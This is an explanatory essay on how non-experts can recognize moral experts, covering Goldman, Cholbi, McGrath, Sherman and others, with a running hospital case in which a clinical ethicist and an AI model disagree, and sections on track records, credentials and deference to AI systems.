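# Recognizing Moral Experts Without Being One

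## What the problem is and where it comes from

The recognition problem in ethics is the difficulty of telling a good moral adviser from a bad one when one cannot judge the advice oneself. In most fields people manage something like this all the time, as when they choose a doctor or an electrician without knowing medicine or wiring. Ethics looks harder because a person must seemingly already know what is right to see who else knows it, and someone who knew that would not need to ask. Plato raised a version of the difficulty about doctors, and in the past few decades philosophers have worked out what it means for moral advice.

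Suppose a hospital board has to decide whether to treat a patient's pneumonia, which antibiotics would probably cure. Some years ago, while healthy, the patient signed a statement refusing life-prolonging treatment in the event of severe dementia. The patient now has severe dementia, can no longer make such decisions, does not remember the statement, and seems to enjoy most days. A clinical ethicist, who advises the hospital on moral questions in patient care, tells the board that the staff should honor the refusal. An AI model that the hospital is testing recommends treatment. The two agree about the diagnosis, the prognosis and the law, which leaves the hospital some discretion. The board members have no training in ethics, their first reactions differ, and they do not trust those reactions.

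The board members are novices because they lack the knowledge of the field that they would need to judge its disputed questions directly. The ethicist and the model are putative experts, which means only that somebody has put them forward as experts. The board wants a moral expert, an adviser who is markedly more reliable than most people about right and wrong and also reliable enough in absolute terms. The second condition rules out cases like one in *Future Selves and Present Moral Philosophers*, where Lohmar (2021) imagines a population so biased that the average person answers moral questions far worse than chance. Someone there who did only slightly worse than chance would be much more reliable than most people but still a bad adviser.

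The board's question is easy to confuse with two others. The first is whether moral experts exist at all. Lohmar argues that they do, and that moral philosophers are plausibly among them. The second is whether there is something wrong with taking a moral view on another person's word, even when you know that person is reliable. Howell (2012), in *Google Morals, Virtue, and the Asymmetry of Deference*, introduces this worry with an imaginary phone app that answers moral questions the way a map app gives directions. Jones and Schroeter (2012), in *Moral expertise*, trace the common view that deference is out of place in morality to doubts about whether expertise exists and doubts about deferring to it. The recognition problem remains even if both worries are resolved, because there could be a moral expert in the room, and it could be proper to follow that expert, and the board could still have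 no idea which of the two it is.

### Doctors, pretenders and blind trust

In Plato's *Charmides*, Socrates and Critias try to define temperance. Critias proposes that it is a "science of science," a knowledge of who knows things and who does not. Socrates grants for the sake of argument that such knowledge is possible and asks what someone could do with it. A doctor knows health through medicine, and a builder knows building through the builder's art. Someone who had only the knowledge of knowledge could perhaps tell that another person knew something, but not what that person knew.

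Socrates argues that this person could not tell a real doctor from a pretender. Medicine differs from other kinds of knowledge by its subject, health and disease, so the examiner must find out whether what the doctor says about them is true and whether what the doctor does about them is right. Only someone who has the medical art can follow either point. So only a doctor can pick out a doctor, and in general, Socrates concludes, "one will only distinguish one's fellow-artist."

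Socrates says a little later that if people did have the skill of detecting knowledge, no false pilot, doctor or general would escape notice, and everyone could leave each task to those who understood it. But he adds that even a city run this way might not do well. Medicine would still produce health and shoemaking would still produce shoes, but whether any of it benefited anyone would depend on a different knowledge, that of good and evil. The hospital board has to ask how to recognize a person who has that knowledge, a question Socrates does not go on to raise.

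As an argument about doctors, the passage overlooks that a patient who cannot follow a doctor's reasoning can still notice getting well. The epistemologist Goldman (2001) makes this reply for laypeople generally in *Experts*, noting that untrained people can watch a repairer work on a broken air conditioner and see that it runs again. Much of the later debate depends on whether ethics has anything that corresponds to the patient's getting well. Goldman got the reference to Plato from Scott LaBarge, who published his own essay on Socrates and moral expertise in 2005. As Bina, Bonicalzi and Croce summarize it in *Epistemic Authorities and Skilled Agents*, LaBarge's complaint is that there might be moral experts whom ordinary people could never identify, because moral truths are out of their reach.

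The modern epistemological discussion starts with two papers by John Hardwig, from 1985 and 1991. Hardwig observed that a layperson normally lacks the expert's reasons. The layperson does not have all the premises, cannot judge how well they support the conclusion, and does not know most of the objections or the replies to them. He concluded that trust in an expert is blind but did not think this fatal, since a person can still gain knowledge by trusting a source that has it. Goldman objects that if the trust is blind, the layperson may gain knowledge but has no rational justification for trusting this source over another. He also thinks the trust need not be blind, because a layperson who lacks the expert's reasons for a conclusion may have other kinds of reasons for thinking that the expert's reasons are good.

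Others tried to justify trust by making it the default. Tyler Burge and Richard Foley held, in different ways, that a hearer may accept what a speaker says without collecting evidence that the speaker is reliable, unless there is stronger reason to doubt it. Goldman does not need to refute this, because it doesn't help in a case like the board's. The board may have a default right to believe each of the ethicist and the model, but it cannot believe both. It has to break the tie with something it learns about the two of them. Goldman uses an example to show how much such learning can matter. You sit in a parked car with your eyes shut while somebody nearby describes the passing traffic, and you believe the descriptions until you open your eyes and see that the speaker is wearing a blindfold.

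### Goldman's version of the problem

For Goldman, an expert in a field has more true beliefs about it, or fewer false ones, than the vast majority of people. Experts must also meet a threshold that does not depend on how accurate other people's beliefs are, though Goldman admits that this threshold is very vague. And they need the skill to use what they know to answer new questions. A *reputational* expert, by contrast, is someone many people believe to be an expert, and the board could easily find out who these people are.

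Grundmann, in *Experts*, a later essay that shares Goldman's main title, finds gaps in this account. Someone who suspends judgment about nearly everything has very few false beliefs but is not an expert. Another example is Max, who knows no mathematics but can get answers whenever he likes from a friend who is a world-famous mathematician. Max's mathematical beliefs are nearly always true, but he isn't a mathematician. Grundmann therefore ties expertise to having more evidence than most people and reasoning better from it. This correction matters less to the board than one might expect, because someone who got moral answers from an expert friend in the same way would serve it perfectly well as long as the friend kept providing them. But to find out whether that person is reliable, the board would have to find out whether the friend is, so it would still have to recognize a moral expert.

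Goldman draws another distinction that is more useful in ethics. A field's primary questions are the ones people who study it want answered, while its secondary questions are about the existing evidence and arguments and what prominent people in the field think of them. An expert in the strong sense knows a great deal about both. Goldman also accepts a weak sense, in which mastery of the secondary questions is enough. Two ethicists could know the literature on advance refusals equally well and reach opposite conclusions about the patient. Both would be experts in the weak sense, though at most one of them would be right.

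Using this definition of an expert, Goldman asks whether a layperson, while remaining a layperson, can justifiably find one of two disagreeing putative experts more credible, and on what basis. He calls this the novice/2-expert problem. The restriction to laypeople matters because specialists have an easier method. A scientist can rate a colleague by comparing the colleague's answers with their own, which Goldman calls *calibration*, a word he borrows from Philip Kitcher. More broadly, calibration means rating a putative expert against any answers one already trusts. Goldman's novice can't do this because they have no opinions in the field, or none firm enough to use for comparison.

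A juror who hears two eyewitnesses contradict each other is in a similar position, and Goldman uses the comparison to show that the position need not be hopeless. The juror did not see the crime, but can find out whether each witness was there and how well each one sees without first deciding who did it. The board does not know what comparable check it could use for moral judgment.

The obstacle is the kind of statement that experts make. Goldman calls a statement *esoteric* if it belongs to the field of expertise and the novice cannot determine whether it is true, and *exoteric* if the novice can. The classification depends on the person and the time. The statement that there will be an eclipse over Santa Fe on April 22, 2130 was esoteric for ordinary people in 2000, but on that day anyone in the street there will be able to check it by looking up. Goldman also notes, crediting Carol Caraway,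 that a statement can be esoteric either because the novice does not understand its technical vocabulary or because the novice understands it but cannot assess it. Moral claims are mostly of the second kind. Every member of the board understands the sentence "the hospital should honor the refusal," and this may well make them feel closer to being able to judge it than they are.

Goldman then lists five sources of evidence that a novice might use:

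- the arguments that the rival experts give for their own views and against each other's;
- agreement from further putative experts on one side or the other;
- appraisals of the rivals by other experts, including the appraisals that stand behind formal credentials;
- the interests and biases of the rivals;
- their track records.

He thinks the last of these may be the best, since a novice who has verified a few experts by their records can go on to trust the people they train and recommend. Still, he calls his ending "decidedly mixed, a cause for neither elation nor gloom," because novices can sometimes establish who the experts are but often can't. Goldman takes his examples from astronomy, medicine, engineering and the courtroom, where statements tend to become exoteric sooner or later, and he does not discuss ethics.

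### The credentials problem

Michael Cholbi did so in 2007, in an argument that he calls the credentials problem. Set out in steps, it runs roughly as follows:

1. Anyone who might look for a moral expert either is one or is not.
2. Moral experts have no need to find other moral experts, because they can work out the answer themselves.
3. To tell whether a putative expert is a genuine one, a person has to tell whether its advice about complex moral situations is correct.
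4. Non-experts do not know enough to tell whether such advice is correct.
5. So the people who could recognize a moral expert have no use for one, and the people who have a use for one cannot recognize one.

Cholbi means the argument to hold whether or not moral experts exist. Raising the standard for moral expertise, for instance by requiring that experts feel moved to act on their own advice, does not help. Even if that were part of what a moral expert is, it would not give a non-expert a usable test.

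Experts consult one another, which seems to contradict the second premise. Cholbi (2018), in *Why Moral Expertise Needs Moral Theory*, defends the premise by distinguishing consultation from trust. To trust testimony is to rely on it without being able to check it fully. Two quantum physicists who compare notes are only consulting, because each can check what the other says. A lawyer who hires another lawyer for her own case does rely on someone else, but on Cholbi's account she is too close to the matter to count as an expert on that occasion. He also allows that moral expertise can be narrow, so that a person may be an authority on the ethics of war and no better than average on corporate accounting. This saves the premise, but if expertise comes in small domains, as Jones and Schroeter also think, then many people who look for a moral expert will be well informed about adjacent questions,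 and very few real cases will involve a helpless novice and an expert on all moral questions.

The argument depends most on its third premise, and Goldman's whole list is in effect an attempt to deny it. Credentials, interests and the other sources on the list are ways of judging the adviser without judging the advice. We have to check separately whether each one works in ethics.

The fourth premise is true of complex situations but false of morality as a whole. Cholbi himself says in his later essay that nearly everyone has basic moral knowledge, such as that there is a presumption against deceiving or injuring people and in favor of keeping promises. The members of the board may not know what to do about this patient, but they know that the staff may not force treatment on a lucid adult just to simplify the paperwork. If an adviser got that wrong, the board would have a reason to doubt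 that adviser's expertise.

The conclusion could therefore mean that a novice cannot recognize a moral expert at all or, more weakly, that a novice cannot do so without relying on some of their own moral beliefs. The argument as it stands supports the weaker reading much better, because the fourth premise does not deny that the novice has easy moral knowledge and gives no reason to think this knowledge is useless.

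Even the weaker reading would set ethics apart from medicine. A patient can learn which of two doctors is better by seeing whose patients recover, without relying on medical opinion. This is an independent check, a way to find out who was right without relying on the judgments in dispute. Ethics seems to lack one. Bina and colleagues explain that in other fields we rate people by how reliably they achieve the field's ends, but in ethics the ends themselves are disputed. If the hospital gives the antibiotics and the patient lives contentedly for another two years, the ethicist has no reason to concede, having never denied that antibiotics work. A board can make some progress by relying on its own moral beliefs, but it takes a risk that the patient choosing a doctor does not, because bad beliefs will lead it to an adviser who shares them.

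Bina and colleagues cite Cholbi as the main representative of the view that identifying moral experts may be an insurmountable problem. One can reach the same conclusion by testing each criterion that epistemologists offer for identifying reliable scientists and finding that none suits morality. Mintz-Woo (2025), in *How moral philosophers can help society*, also accepts Cholbi's point. He writes that even if one group of people systematically arrived at the right moral beliefs more often than others, there would be no generally reliable way to identify that group.

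Not everyone is so pessimistic. Archard (2011) argues against moral expertise in *Why moral philosophers are not and should not be moral experts*, but he rejects the lack of a clear way to identify moral experts as a ground for skepticism about it. Other doubts about moral advice don't concern recognition. According to Mintz-Woo, Alison Hills objects in *Moral Testimony and Moral Epistemology* (2009) that a person who believes or acts merely on somebody else's word does not earn full moral credit for it. One can accept this objection to deferring and still think the board can find the right person to ask.

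### What there is to recognize

So far "moral expert" has meant someone who gets the answers right. People also use the phrase for other kinds of expert, some of them much easier to recognize. According to Cholbi's summary, Julia Driver distinguishes three kinds of moral expert: *judges*, who are especially good at reaching correct verdicts; *practitioners*, who act better than most people; and *analysts*, who have more insight into the nature of morality. Similarly, a fluent speaker, a grammarian and a poet are all experts in a language, and a person can be any one of them without being either of the others.

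The board needs a judge, someone with sound moral judgment, but laypeople tend to picture a practitioner, someone who behaves well. *Lay beliefs in moral expertise* reports studies in which laypeople associated moral experts with a virtuous character and with behavior directed at the good of others, and gave formal education and training less weight than they did for other kinds of expert. Bina and colleagues argue that sound judgment and good conduct don't always go together, so an admirable person may give poor advice about a hard case, and someone who understands the case very well may behave badly. They conclude that there is more than one legitimate kind of moral expert. That seems right, but it means that a board that goes by character is selecting for good conduct in the hope of getting sound judgment. The AI model presents a further complication, since a system may give acceptable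 answers because of the considerations that make them acceptable or for some quite different reason.

The analyst is the easiest of the three to test for. Peter Singer and Deane Wells proposed in 1984 that a moral expert is someone who understands moral concepts and the main ethical theories, can build good moral arguments and find the faults in bad ones, and has the relevant facts. Schaefer and Savulescu (2019) give a longer list for what they call a reliable moral judge: logical competence, conceptual understanding, knowledge of the empirical facts, openness to revising one's opinions, understanding of other people's points of view, and avoidance of bias. Bina and colleagues, from whom these summaries come, note that such lists are attractive because one can check the items without first settling any moral dispute. For example, an examiner can test whether a candidate spots an inconsistency.

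The board wanted more accurate verdicts, but the items on the list don't guarantee them. Those items make up *ethics expertise*, which is skill in moral argument, concepts, theories and relevant facts. Mintz-Woo makes the gap precise using the distinction between valid and sound arguments. A valid argument's conclusion follows from its premises, and a sound argument is a valid one whose premises are also true. His Weak Moral Experts know the moral positions that people think might be correct and can reliably draw conclusions that follow from them. Strong Moral Experts know which position is correct, so their conclusions are true.

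Suppose the ethicist's argument starts from the premise that people are entitled to govern their own futures, including futures in which they will have lost the ability to choose, while the model's argument starts from the premise that a hospital owes its care to the patient as that patient is now. Both arguments could be valid and get full marks from an examiner. Mintz-Woo thinks weak experts are still useful because they can show the public what each position commits people to and what they would give up by accepting it. This would help the board, but the board would still have to choose between the premises.

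Philosophers disagree about which kind of expertise their training gives them. *An Empirical Perspective on Moral Expertise*, by Bina and colleagues, reports a survey of 4,087 philosophers in 96 countries, the vast majority of whom believe in moral expertise. Almost 40 percent credited philosophers with superior analytical skills in moral matters, and almost 50 percent credited them with both those skills and better knowledge of what is right to do on particular occasions. The respondents were judging their own profession, so one would want to discount their opinion a little. The survey is more useful as a sign of how differently two people may understand the recommendation "ask a philosopher."

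In a later essay, Cholbi sets an even stricter requirement, arguing that a moral expert must know the correct or best moral theory and draw on it in giving advice. If utilitarianism (the theory that one should do whatever brings about the most well-being overall) is correct, a moral expert must be a utilitarian and support the advice on utilitarian grounds. If Kantianism is correct, the expert must be a Kantian. This requirement can be disputed. Grundmann counts the mathematician Ramanujan as an expert, even though he could see the solutions to difficult problems without having proofs of them. Similarly, a moral adviser who was always right but unable to say why would meet a definition of expertise based on reliability, though not Cholbi's. But other mathematicians could look for proofs of what Ramanujan had seen, and moral philosophers have no agreed procedure of that kind. If Cholbi is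 right, the board would have to know which moral theory is correct before it could be sure of its adviser, and the philosophers it might consult disagree about which one is.

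## Checking a record of past moral judgments

The hospital board could choose more easily between the ethicist and the model if it could look up how often each had been right. Goldman thinks a track record may be the best source of evidence, but using one looks like calibration, which he says a novice can't do. To score someone's past answers, the board would have to know the correct ones.

He replies that a statement can be esoteric when an expert makes it and exoteric later, as with the eclipse of 2130, and that a novice can then check it and find out who got it right beforehand. Novices can also check repairs and medical treatments, for instance by seeing that treated patients recover faster than untreated ones. If one person repeatedly gets such answers right, a novice can infer that this person has some special information or method, without learning what it is.

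Luck might explain one success but not a long run of them, especially where a question has many possible answers. Goldman notes that a doctor has tens of thousands of medicines to choose from. If exactly one in 10,000 would cure a given patient, a guesser would cure two such patients in a row once in 100 million attempts. Moral questions often have only two possible answers, yes or no, so it takes a longer record to rule out luck. If an adviser gave 20 verdicts on whether some act was permissible by tossing a coin, at least 18 would be correct only about 0.02 percent of the time (in 211 of the 1,048,576 possible sequences of tosses). An adviser with 18 correct verdicts out of 20 is therefore almost certainly not guessing.

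But somebody has to mark the 20 verdicts. Suppose the board marks them by its own opinions, 12 of which are correct. A perfect adviser would agree with the board on those 12 and disagree on the other eight, scoring 12. An adviser who shared all the board's opinions, including its eight mistakes, would score 20. The board would then choose the worse adviser, and the arithmetic about coins would make it very confident in that choice. More cases would not help, because the board would still be measuring agreement with its own opinions.

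### Does ethics have anything like the weather?

Sarah McGrath argued in 2008 that nobody is in a position to check whether a person's past moral judgments were right. Sherman (2014), in *Moral Disagreement and Epistemic Advantages*, sets out her argument before replying to it. McGrath starts from Henry Sidgwick's description of a condition in which another person's judgment contradicts mine and I have no more reason to suspect an error in that person than in myself. She thinks our beliefs about hotly contested moral questions are in this condition. In disputes about evolution or global warming, one can escape it by pointing out that the experts are on one's side. In ethics, she argues, we can't tell who the experts are, because philosophers have not converged on answers and we have no independent check, "one not itself subject to significant controversy," on who is getting things right.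 She allows that there could be moral experts, but claims that neither they nor anyone else could currently identify them.

In *Sarah McGrath*, an episode of their bioethics podcast, Pierson and Gibert asked McGrath how one might find a moral expert. She explained that we have no independent way to check whose moral judgments are reliable. We can check a weather app's forecast of rain within half an hour by going outside, and we can test two cobblers' rival theories of shoemaking by wearing the shoes. But when Peter Singer's utilitarianism and Christine Korsgaard's Kantianism lead to different answers, we would have to use our own moral judgment to find out which philosopher is more reliable.

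McGrath's wording supports a narrower claim than readers may take from it. Someone who checks a weather forecast by looking out of the window relies on eyesight, and nobody can confirm that the senses are reliable without using them. The check still works because the forecasters don't dispute that people can see rain. A moral judgment could likewise be used to check others if nobody in the dispute contested it. And if a check were worthless whenever it relied on any moral judgment, the board would have no grounds for its own belief that slavery was wrong. Archard observes that modern moral philosophy treats even a developed theory as anchored in the basic precepts that ordinary people already live by. If so, the board has at least some of what it needs to check a record of moral judgments.

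Several things might serve as a check on past moral judgments, as the weather does on forecasts. Each requires the scorer to make some moral judgment, and how useful the check is depends on whether the rival advisers disagree about that judgment.

### People who condemned slavery early

The closest thing in ethics to a correctly predicted eclipse is a verdict that most contemporaries reject but nearly everybody accepts a century or two later. McGrath gave the examples of Jeremy Bentham on the treatment of animals and John Stuart Mill on the position of women. Pierson and Gibert suggested to her that utilitarians were early on many issues, including slavery, prison reform, and the rights of women and gay people. She agreed that such a record would count in their favor, although one would also have to look at how Kantians and others did. When pressed, she also agreed that it would lend some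 support to utilitarians' current views on the importance of future people.

This method scores past judgments against present-day moral opinion, so it works best on questions that later generations have settled most completely. It works for slavery because the ethicist, the model and the board all agree about it. Sherman points out that equality between men and women is still contested in much of the world, so scoring views on it relies on a more controversial judgment. The moral claims of animals and future people are more controversial still.

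A more serious problem with checking past moral judgments is biased sampling. People who question the norms of their time propose many different alternatives, and some have called for eugenics or forced religious conversion. Later generations tend to remember the critics they agree with and forget the rest. If 5,000 people decided 20 moral questions by tossing coins, we should expect about one of them to get 18 or more right, and a historian who had heard only of that person would see an impressive record produced by chance. To rule out this explanation, anyone scoring a person or school of thought needs everything they said about contested questions, including their mistakes.

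Fuller records tend to be less flattering. William Wilberforce led the campaign in Parliament against the British slave trade, which Parliament abolished in 1807. The Acton Institute's *Heroes and Monsters* recounts that in the same year he wrote that slavery itself should continue for a while, because the enslaved were not yet capable of enjoying freedom. A scorer could count this as one right verdict and one wrong one, as a single verdict that was half right, or as an error about slavery that outweighs the insight about the trade. To choose among these, the scorer has to judge how serious the error was.

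The famous abolitionists may also have been less unusual in their judgment than in their conduct. In Asterisk's interview *Making Sense of Moral Change*, the interviewer and a historian discuss the many people who were horrified when they learned about the Atlantic slave trade, saw slavery as evil, and then did nothing. If that judgment was so common, making it is weak evidence of exceptional moral judgment. The campaigners stood out because they acted on it, which is admirable but is not what the board is looking for in an adviser.

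Even a genuine record of early verdicts belongs to people who are now dead, so to use it the board would have to find something Bentham and Mill had in common with one of its present advisers. Good reasoning is the obvious candidate, and McGrath thinks Bentham reached his view of animals by applying an abstract principle about suffering. But she thinks American opinion about same-sex couples changed quickly in the 1990s because well-liked public figures came out as gay. She therefore doubts that successful reformers share traits one could look for. Rehren and Blunden (2024) go further in *Let's not get ahead of ourselves*, arguing that we have no idea whether moral reasoning causes moral progress. If they are right, the board can't assume that later generations will agree with the adviser who reasons more carefully.

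In the same conversation, McGrath raised a further difficulty for people judging a moral critic of their own time. When a whole society does something wrong, many otherwise decent people take part, and their participation is some evidence that the practice is acceptable. This gave the people who most needed to recognize an early critic of slavery a respectable reason to ignore that critic.

### Hindsight and results

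An individual can sometimes check advice much sooner than a society can. McGrath imagines two people who have often disagreed about moral questions. After more reflection and experience, the first has usually come to agree with the second. The first person may then reasonably think that the second is more likely to be right about the questions they still disagree on.

Here a later version of the novice does the scoring, and Lohmar gives a reason to trust the later version more than the earlier one. Someone who faces a serious moral decision usually prepares for it by gathering facts, thinking about similar cases, looking for their own biases and talking to people whose judgment they respect. Afterward they can often see that their first reaction was partial or missed something important. They expected to improve before they began, or they wouldn't have prepared. Lohmar concludes that our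 prepared future selves are our epistemic superiors on the questions they have prepared for, meaning that they are more likely than we are to answer those questions correctly.

His argument is about preparation, however, and people can look back on a decision without having done any. A daughter who followed an ethicist's advice to stop her father's treatment has a strong motive to believe that the advice was good. Agreement from people who reflected carefully is also questionable if they did so in the adviser's company, because an adviser who is merely persuasive will also win many people over. The best witnesses would be people who rejected the advice at the time and later came to agree with it for reasons they found on their own. A hospital could look for such people among the families it has dealt with, but it could not rely on the patient in the present case, who no longer remembers signing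 the refusal.

One could instead check how people's lives go after they take the advice. Suppose several people in a small town begin to follow a neighbor's moral advice, nothing else important changes for them, and their marriages and friendships improve. The best explanation might be that the neighbor understands what people owe each other. This method avoids the objection that only an expert could assess the record. Whoever assesses it needs only the elementary judgment that a family is better off on speaking terms, and someone can know this and still need advice about how to reconcile.

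Doing the right thing often makes a person's own life worse. An employee who follows good advice and reports a fraud may lose their job, while a man who follows bad advice and cheats his sister out of an inheritance may live comfortably. If the scorer counts only the benefits to the person advised, selfish advice will score well. Counting the effects on everyone requires someone to decide how to weigh one person's loss against another's gain, which is one of the main things moral theories disagree about. Judging advice by its results is safest when the advice is about relationships in which everyone involved wants much the same outcome.

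McGrath suggested to Pierson and Gibert that whole societies give similar feedback. Many people think that things go worse for a society when its policies are immoral, and unrest is some evidence of injustice. She therefore sees the difference between ethics and other fields as one of degree. The evidence is weak, though, because a frightened population may stay quiet and a privileged one may riot over losing advantages it should never have had. To interpret unrest correctly, an observer needs to know whether the protesters have a just complaint.

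Some of what a moral adviser says is factual. An ethicist may predict that a patient will pull out a feeding tube, or that a family will accept a decision once someone explains it, and the staff can count how often such predictions come true. A bad record would be a good reason to look for another adviser, but a good one would justify only what McGrath calls impure moral deference, which is accepting someone's moral opinion because that person knows more of the non-moral facts. Her example is a student who believes a history professor about which Nazi was the worst, because the professor knows what each of them did. The board's two advisers agree about the medical facts, so the board could not choose between them by their skill at prediction.

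### Records in medical ethics

Pierson and Gibert observe that clinicians who call for an ethics consultation treat it much like a cardiology consultation for an abnormal heartbeat. Hospital staff can see whether the heartbeat returns to normal. They might hope for a similar way to check advice in a narrow practical field like medical ethics, even if there is none for ethics as a whole.

Moral judgments can sometimes be checked independently. For example, an unconscious patient's children might disagree about whether their mother would want a risky operation. An ethicist talks to them, reads her old letters and concludes that she would. The surgeons operate, and she wakes up and says whether the ethicist was right. Twenty cases like this would make a useful record, and getting 18 right by luck would be as unlikely as in the earlier calculation. The scoring assumes that the patient's own wishes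 should settle the matter, which is itself a moral judgment, but hardly anyone in a modern hospital disputes it for a competent adult, so the check doesn't depend on a contested moral view.

The dementia case is different because the dispute is over which of the patient's wishes should take priority. The ethicist's recommendation follows what the patient wanted years ago, and the model's follows what the patient seems to want now. Even a perfect record of finding out what unconscious people would have wanted doesn't show that the ethicist is right about this. Whoever scored the ethicist on past dementia cases would first have to decide which wishes count. If the hospital used the decisions of courts or later committees as the standard, it would measure only how well the ethicist predicts those decisions.

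A record is easiest to compile where people in a field already agree on their goals, but hospitals tend to ask for moral advice where they don't. Other specialized fields are likely to have the same problem. A record of easier judgments, such as what patients wanted, still has some use, because an ethicist who often got those wrong would be a poor choice for the harder cases too.

### Reasons to suspect one side

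Sherman accepts that we have no independent check on the accuracy of moral beliefs, but he thinks we can still have good reason to believe that one side of a dispute is more likely to be wrong, even if we can't say who the experts are. McGrath had already conceded some of this. She allowed that we may discount people whose judgment depends entirely on fallacious arguments. After an objection from Nathan King, she also agreed that the abolitionists had good reason to think that money from the slave trade had skewed their opponents' moral judgment. Money distorts beliefs in areas where we can check the results, and Sherman thinks we may infer by induction that it distorts moral beliefs too, even though no one had a direct test showing this.

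McGrath then asked whether there is any current controversy in which one side so clearly suffers from false information, bad arguments or bias. Sherman answers with same-sex marriage and the equality of women, both of which he supports. To avoid simply assuming that his opponents are wrong, he proposes that a person may claim an advantage in judging a moral dispute when three conditions hold:

- most people who have an opinion on the matter agree that it is an advantage;
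- the people who supposedly lack it would probably admit, on reflection, that it is one;
- there is a plausible explanation of why they have not noticed that they lack it.

Sherman has heard moving sermons in favor of same-sex marriage, but these fail the test because his opponents would call them indoctrination. Willingness to reconsider passes because most people can see, at least in those who disagree with them, that a person who refuses to consider being mistaken will keep any mistakes they have made. Sherman suspects that many opponents of same-sex marriage do not notice this problem in themselves because they believe it would be wrong to doubt their religion.

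Another of Sherman's examples relies less on moral progress. Nearly everyone, whatever their moral outlook, believes that some past reform was right and that people resisted it for a generation or more. So nearly everyone has a reason to suspect that people cling to familiar moral views for too long. This argument requires agreement only that some changes were improvements, whereas an argument from slavery or women's rights requires agreement about which ones were. Sherman acknowledges that the argument is limited, because many new moral ideas have caught on briefly and then disappeared. He suggests treating a very new moral view with suspicion until it has lasted a few generations.

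Sherman admits that he has no hard data on how common these faults are among his opponents, and that his only evidence that his own side lacks comparable ones is that he has looked and not found any. He therefore treats each diagnosis as a hypothesis to test. For instance, he wonders whether people oppose physician-assisted suicide partly because they dislike thinking about their own deaths. If so, people who have to face death should be more likely to approve of assisted suicide, other things being equal, and a survey could check this. Until someone runs one, he might vote to legalize the practice in one state but would hesitate over a constitutional guarantee for the whole country.

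The survey would be a kind of independent check, because nobody would have to decide whether assisted suicide is permissible in order to run it. But it would not settle that question. If the dying did turn out to be more favorable, they might be seeing the matter more clearly, or they might be afraid of becoming a burden. Similarly, if the board learns that the ethicist never reconsiders an opinion, it has a reason to give the ethicist's advice less weight, but it has not learned that the model is reliable. Even if the model is the better adviser of the two, it may well not be good enough to follow.

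### Track records for AI models

The case for deferring to an AI system is strongest where somebody can check its answers. *Epistemic Deference to AI* (Lange 2025) discusses the track-record argument, due to Joseph Raz and Linda Zagzebski, which holds that if a source is reliably better than you are, you will be more accurate if you adopt its answers outright than if you mix in your own opinion. Suppose a system identifies tumors correctly in 90 percent of scans and a doctor does so in 70 percent. If the doctor overrules the system on a hunch, with no way to tell which scans it gets wrong, the doctor will usually replace a better answer with a worse one. We can know the two percentages because a biopsy or the later course of the disease shows who was right.

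Lange himself thinks the argument goes too far, partly because a system's success may lead its users to assume that it has already accounted for everything they know. He proposes that people defer to a system that has proven reliable, except in four circumstances: when the question lies outside the system's validated domain, when there is evidence of bias or recurring errors, when a comparably reliable authority disagrees, and when the user has reasons the system probably did not take into account.

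The first of these applies to the board. Even an excellent record of reading scans would give the board no reason to follow the model on whether to honor the refusal. The third may also apply, since the ethicist disagrees with the model, but the board can't tell whether the ethicist is comparably reliable.

Testers can give an AI model thousands of moral cases in a short time, so they can get a long enough record more easily than with a human adviser. They still have to mark the answers, and marking them against answers people wrote in advance has its own problems. Condemning slavery today is not evidence of a model's foresight, because the model learned from many texts that already condemned it. A fair test of foresight would use a model trained only on writing from before opinion changed.

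ProgressGym, a 2024 project, comes close to this. It uses language models trained on historical text from different centuries to study whether AI systems can follow changes in human values and anticipate the next ones. The standard of comparison is later texts, so a model that does well is good at forecasting what people will come to believe. The model would score just as well for correctly forecasting a change for the worse. We can add the premise that ending slavery was an improvement, since almost nobody now denies it. But if a model predicted that hospitals in 2100 will honor refusals like this patient's, the board would still need a reason to think those hospitals will have the better view.

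## Relying on credentials and on agreement among experts

The board can't check whether the ethicist's past verdicts were right, but it can read the ethicist's résumé. Suppose it lists a doctorate in philosophy, a professional certificate and 15 years of experience in hospitals. People who know nothing about surgery rely on similar credentials when they choose a surgeon.

Goldman treats credentials as a form of agreement. Established authorities certify trainees who, in their judgment, have mastered the methods and know or believe the propositions that the authorities consider fundamental to the field. A diploma is therefore evidence that earlier experts agreed with its holder about methods and basic facts. To trust it, a novice needs a reason to trust those earlier experts, who were themselves certified by still earlier ones.

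On Goldman's account, a chain of training and endorsement has to start with someone whose track record novices have been able to check. If surgeons whose patients recovered unusually often train other surgeons, the trainees have plausibly learned much of the same information and technique. The proven surgeons can also vouch for colleagues they never taught. Goldman adds that some experts teach better than others or set stricter standards, so it helps to know something about the training. But strict training is little evidence of expertise if the first teachers had none to pass on. A college of astrologers could set difficult exams and fail half its students without making its graduates' horoscopes any more accurate.

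Goldman cites Robyn Dawes, who in 1994 questioned whether mental health professionals had real expertise despite their many credentials. Researchers can investigate such a charge by comparing how the patients of licensed and unlicensed therapists fare. They can't compare ethicists with and without doctorates in the same way, because they would first have to know which of the ethicists' verdicts were right.

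A chain of credentials could start in ethics for a few narrow skills. An ethicist who had repeatedly worked out what unconscious patients wanted, as the patients later confirmed, could train others, and the board would have good reason to trust the trainees on that point. But the board needs to know which of a patient's conflicting wishes should take priority, and no one has a confirmed record on that question with which to start a chain.

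### What a qualification in ethics certifies

Clinical ethicists in the United States can earn a credential called the HEC-C through the American Society for Bioethics and Humanities (ASBH). ASBH's *Healthcare Ethics Consultant-Certified Program* describes it as endorsing a person's "knowledge of key concepts in healthcare ethics, affirming basic competence." ASBH offers candidates a review course covering ethical concepts, health law, the clinical context and hospital policies. According to *Update on National Certification for Individuals Who Perform Ethics Consults*, the certifying commission hired a testing company, enlisted volunteers to develop the questions and set the passing score using the testing industry's best practices.

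All this helps a hospital avoid hiring someone who doesn't know the law on advance refusals. But a candidate who would honor the patient's refusal and one who would give the antibiotics could both pass. The philosopher Martin Hoffmann, who applied Goldman's criteria to morality in 2012, objects to relying on academic degrees for the same reason. A degree in ethics certifies that someone has learned a method, not that their moral verdicts are true.

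In physics, examiners require both things Goldman mentions. A student who had mastered the mathematics but denied the conservation of energy would not get a doctorate. A philosophy department, however, will award one for a well-argued thesis on either side of the dispute about advance refusals. Its examiners do expect some moral beliefs, such as that cruelty is wrong, but the board already has those. Watson and Guidry-Grimes, who introduce a 2018 collection of essays on moral expertise, note the growing number of degrees and fellowships in clinical ethics and ask, "What sort of expertise are they credentialing?" It seems to be mostly ethics expertise.

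The ethicist's 15 years in hospitals are also a credential in Goldman's sense. But people learn from experience only if they find out when they have made a mistake, and an ethicist who moves on to the next case as soon as a patient goes home may have given the same bad advice for 15 years. *Moral Expertise in Clinical Ethics* argues that clinical ethicists can be moral experts, but concedes that their working conditions make such expertise harder to acquire and to identify. It recommends studying how those conditions affect whether ethicists get adequate feedback on their advice.

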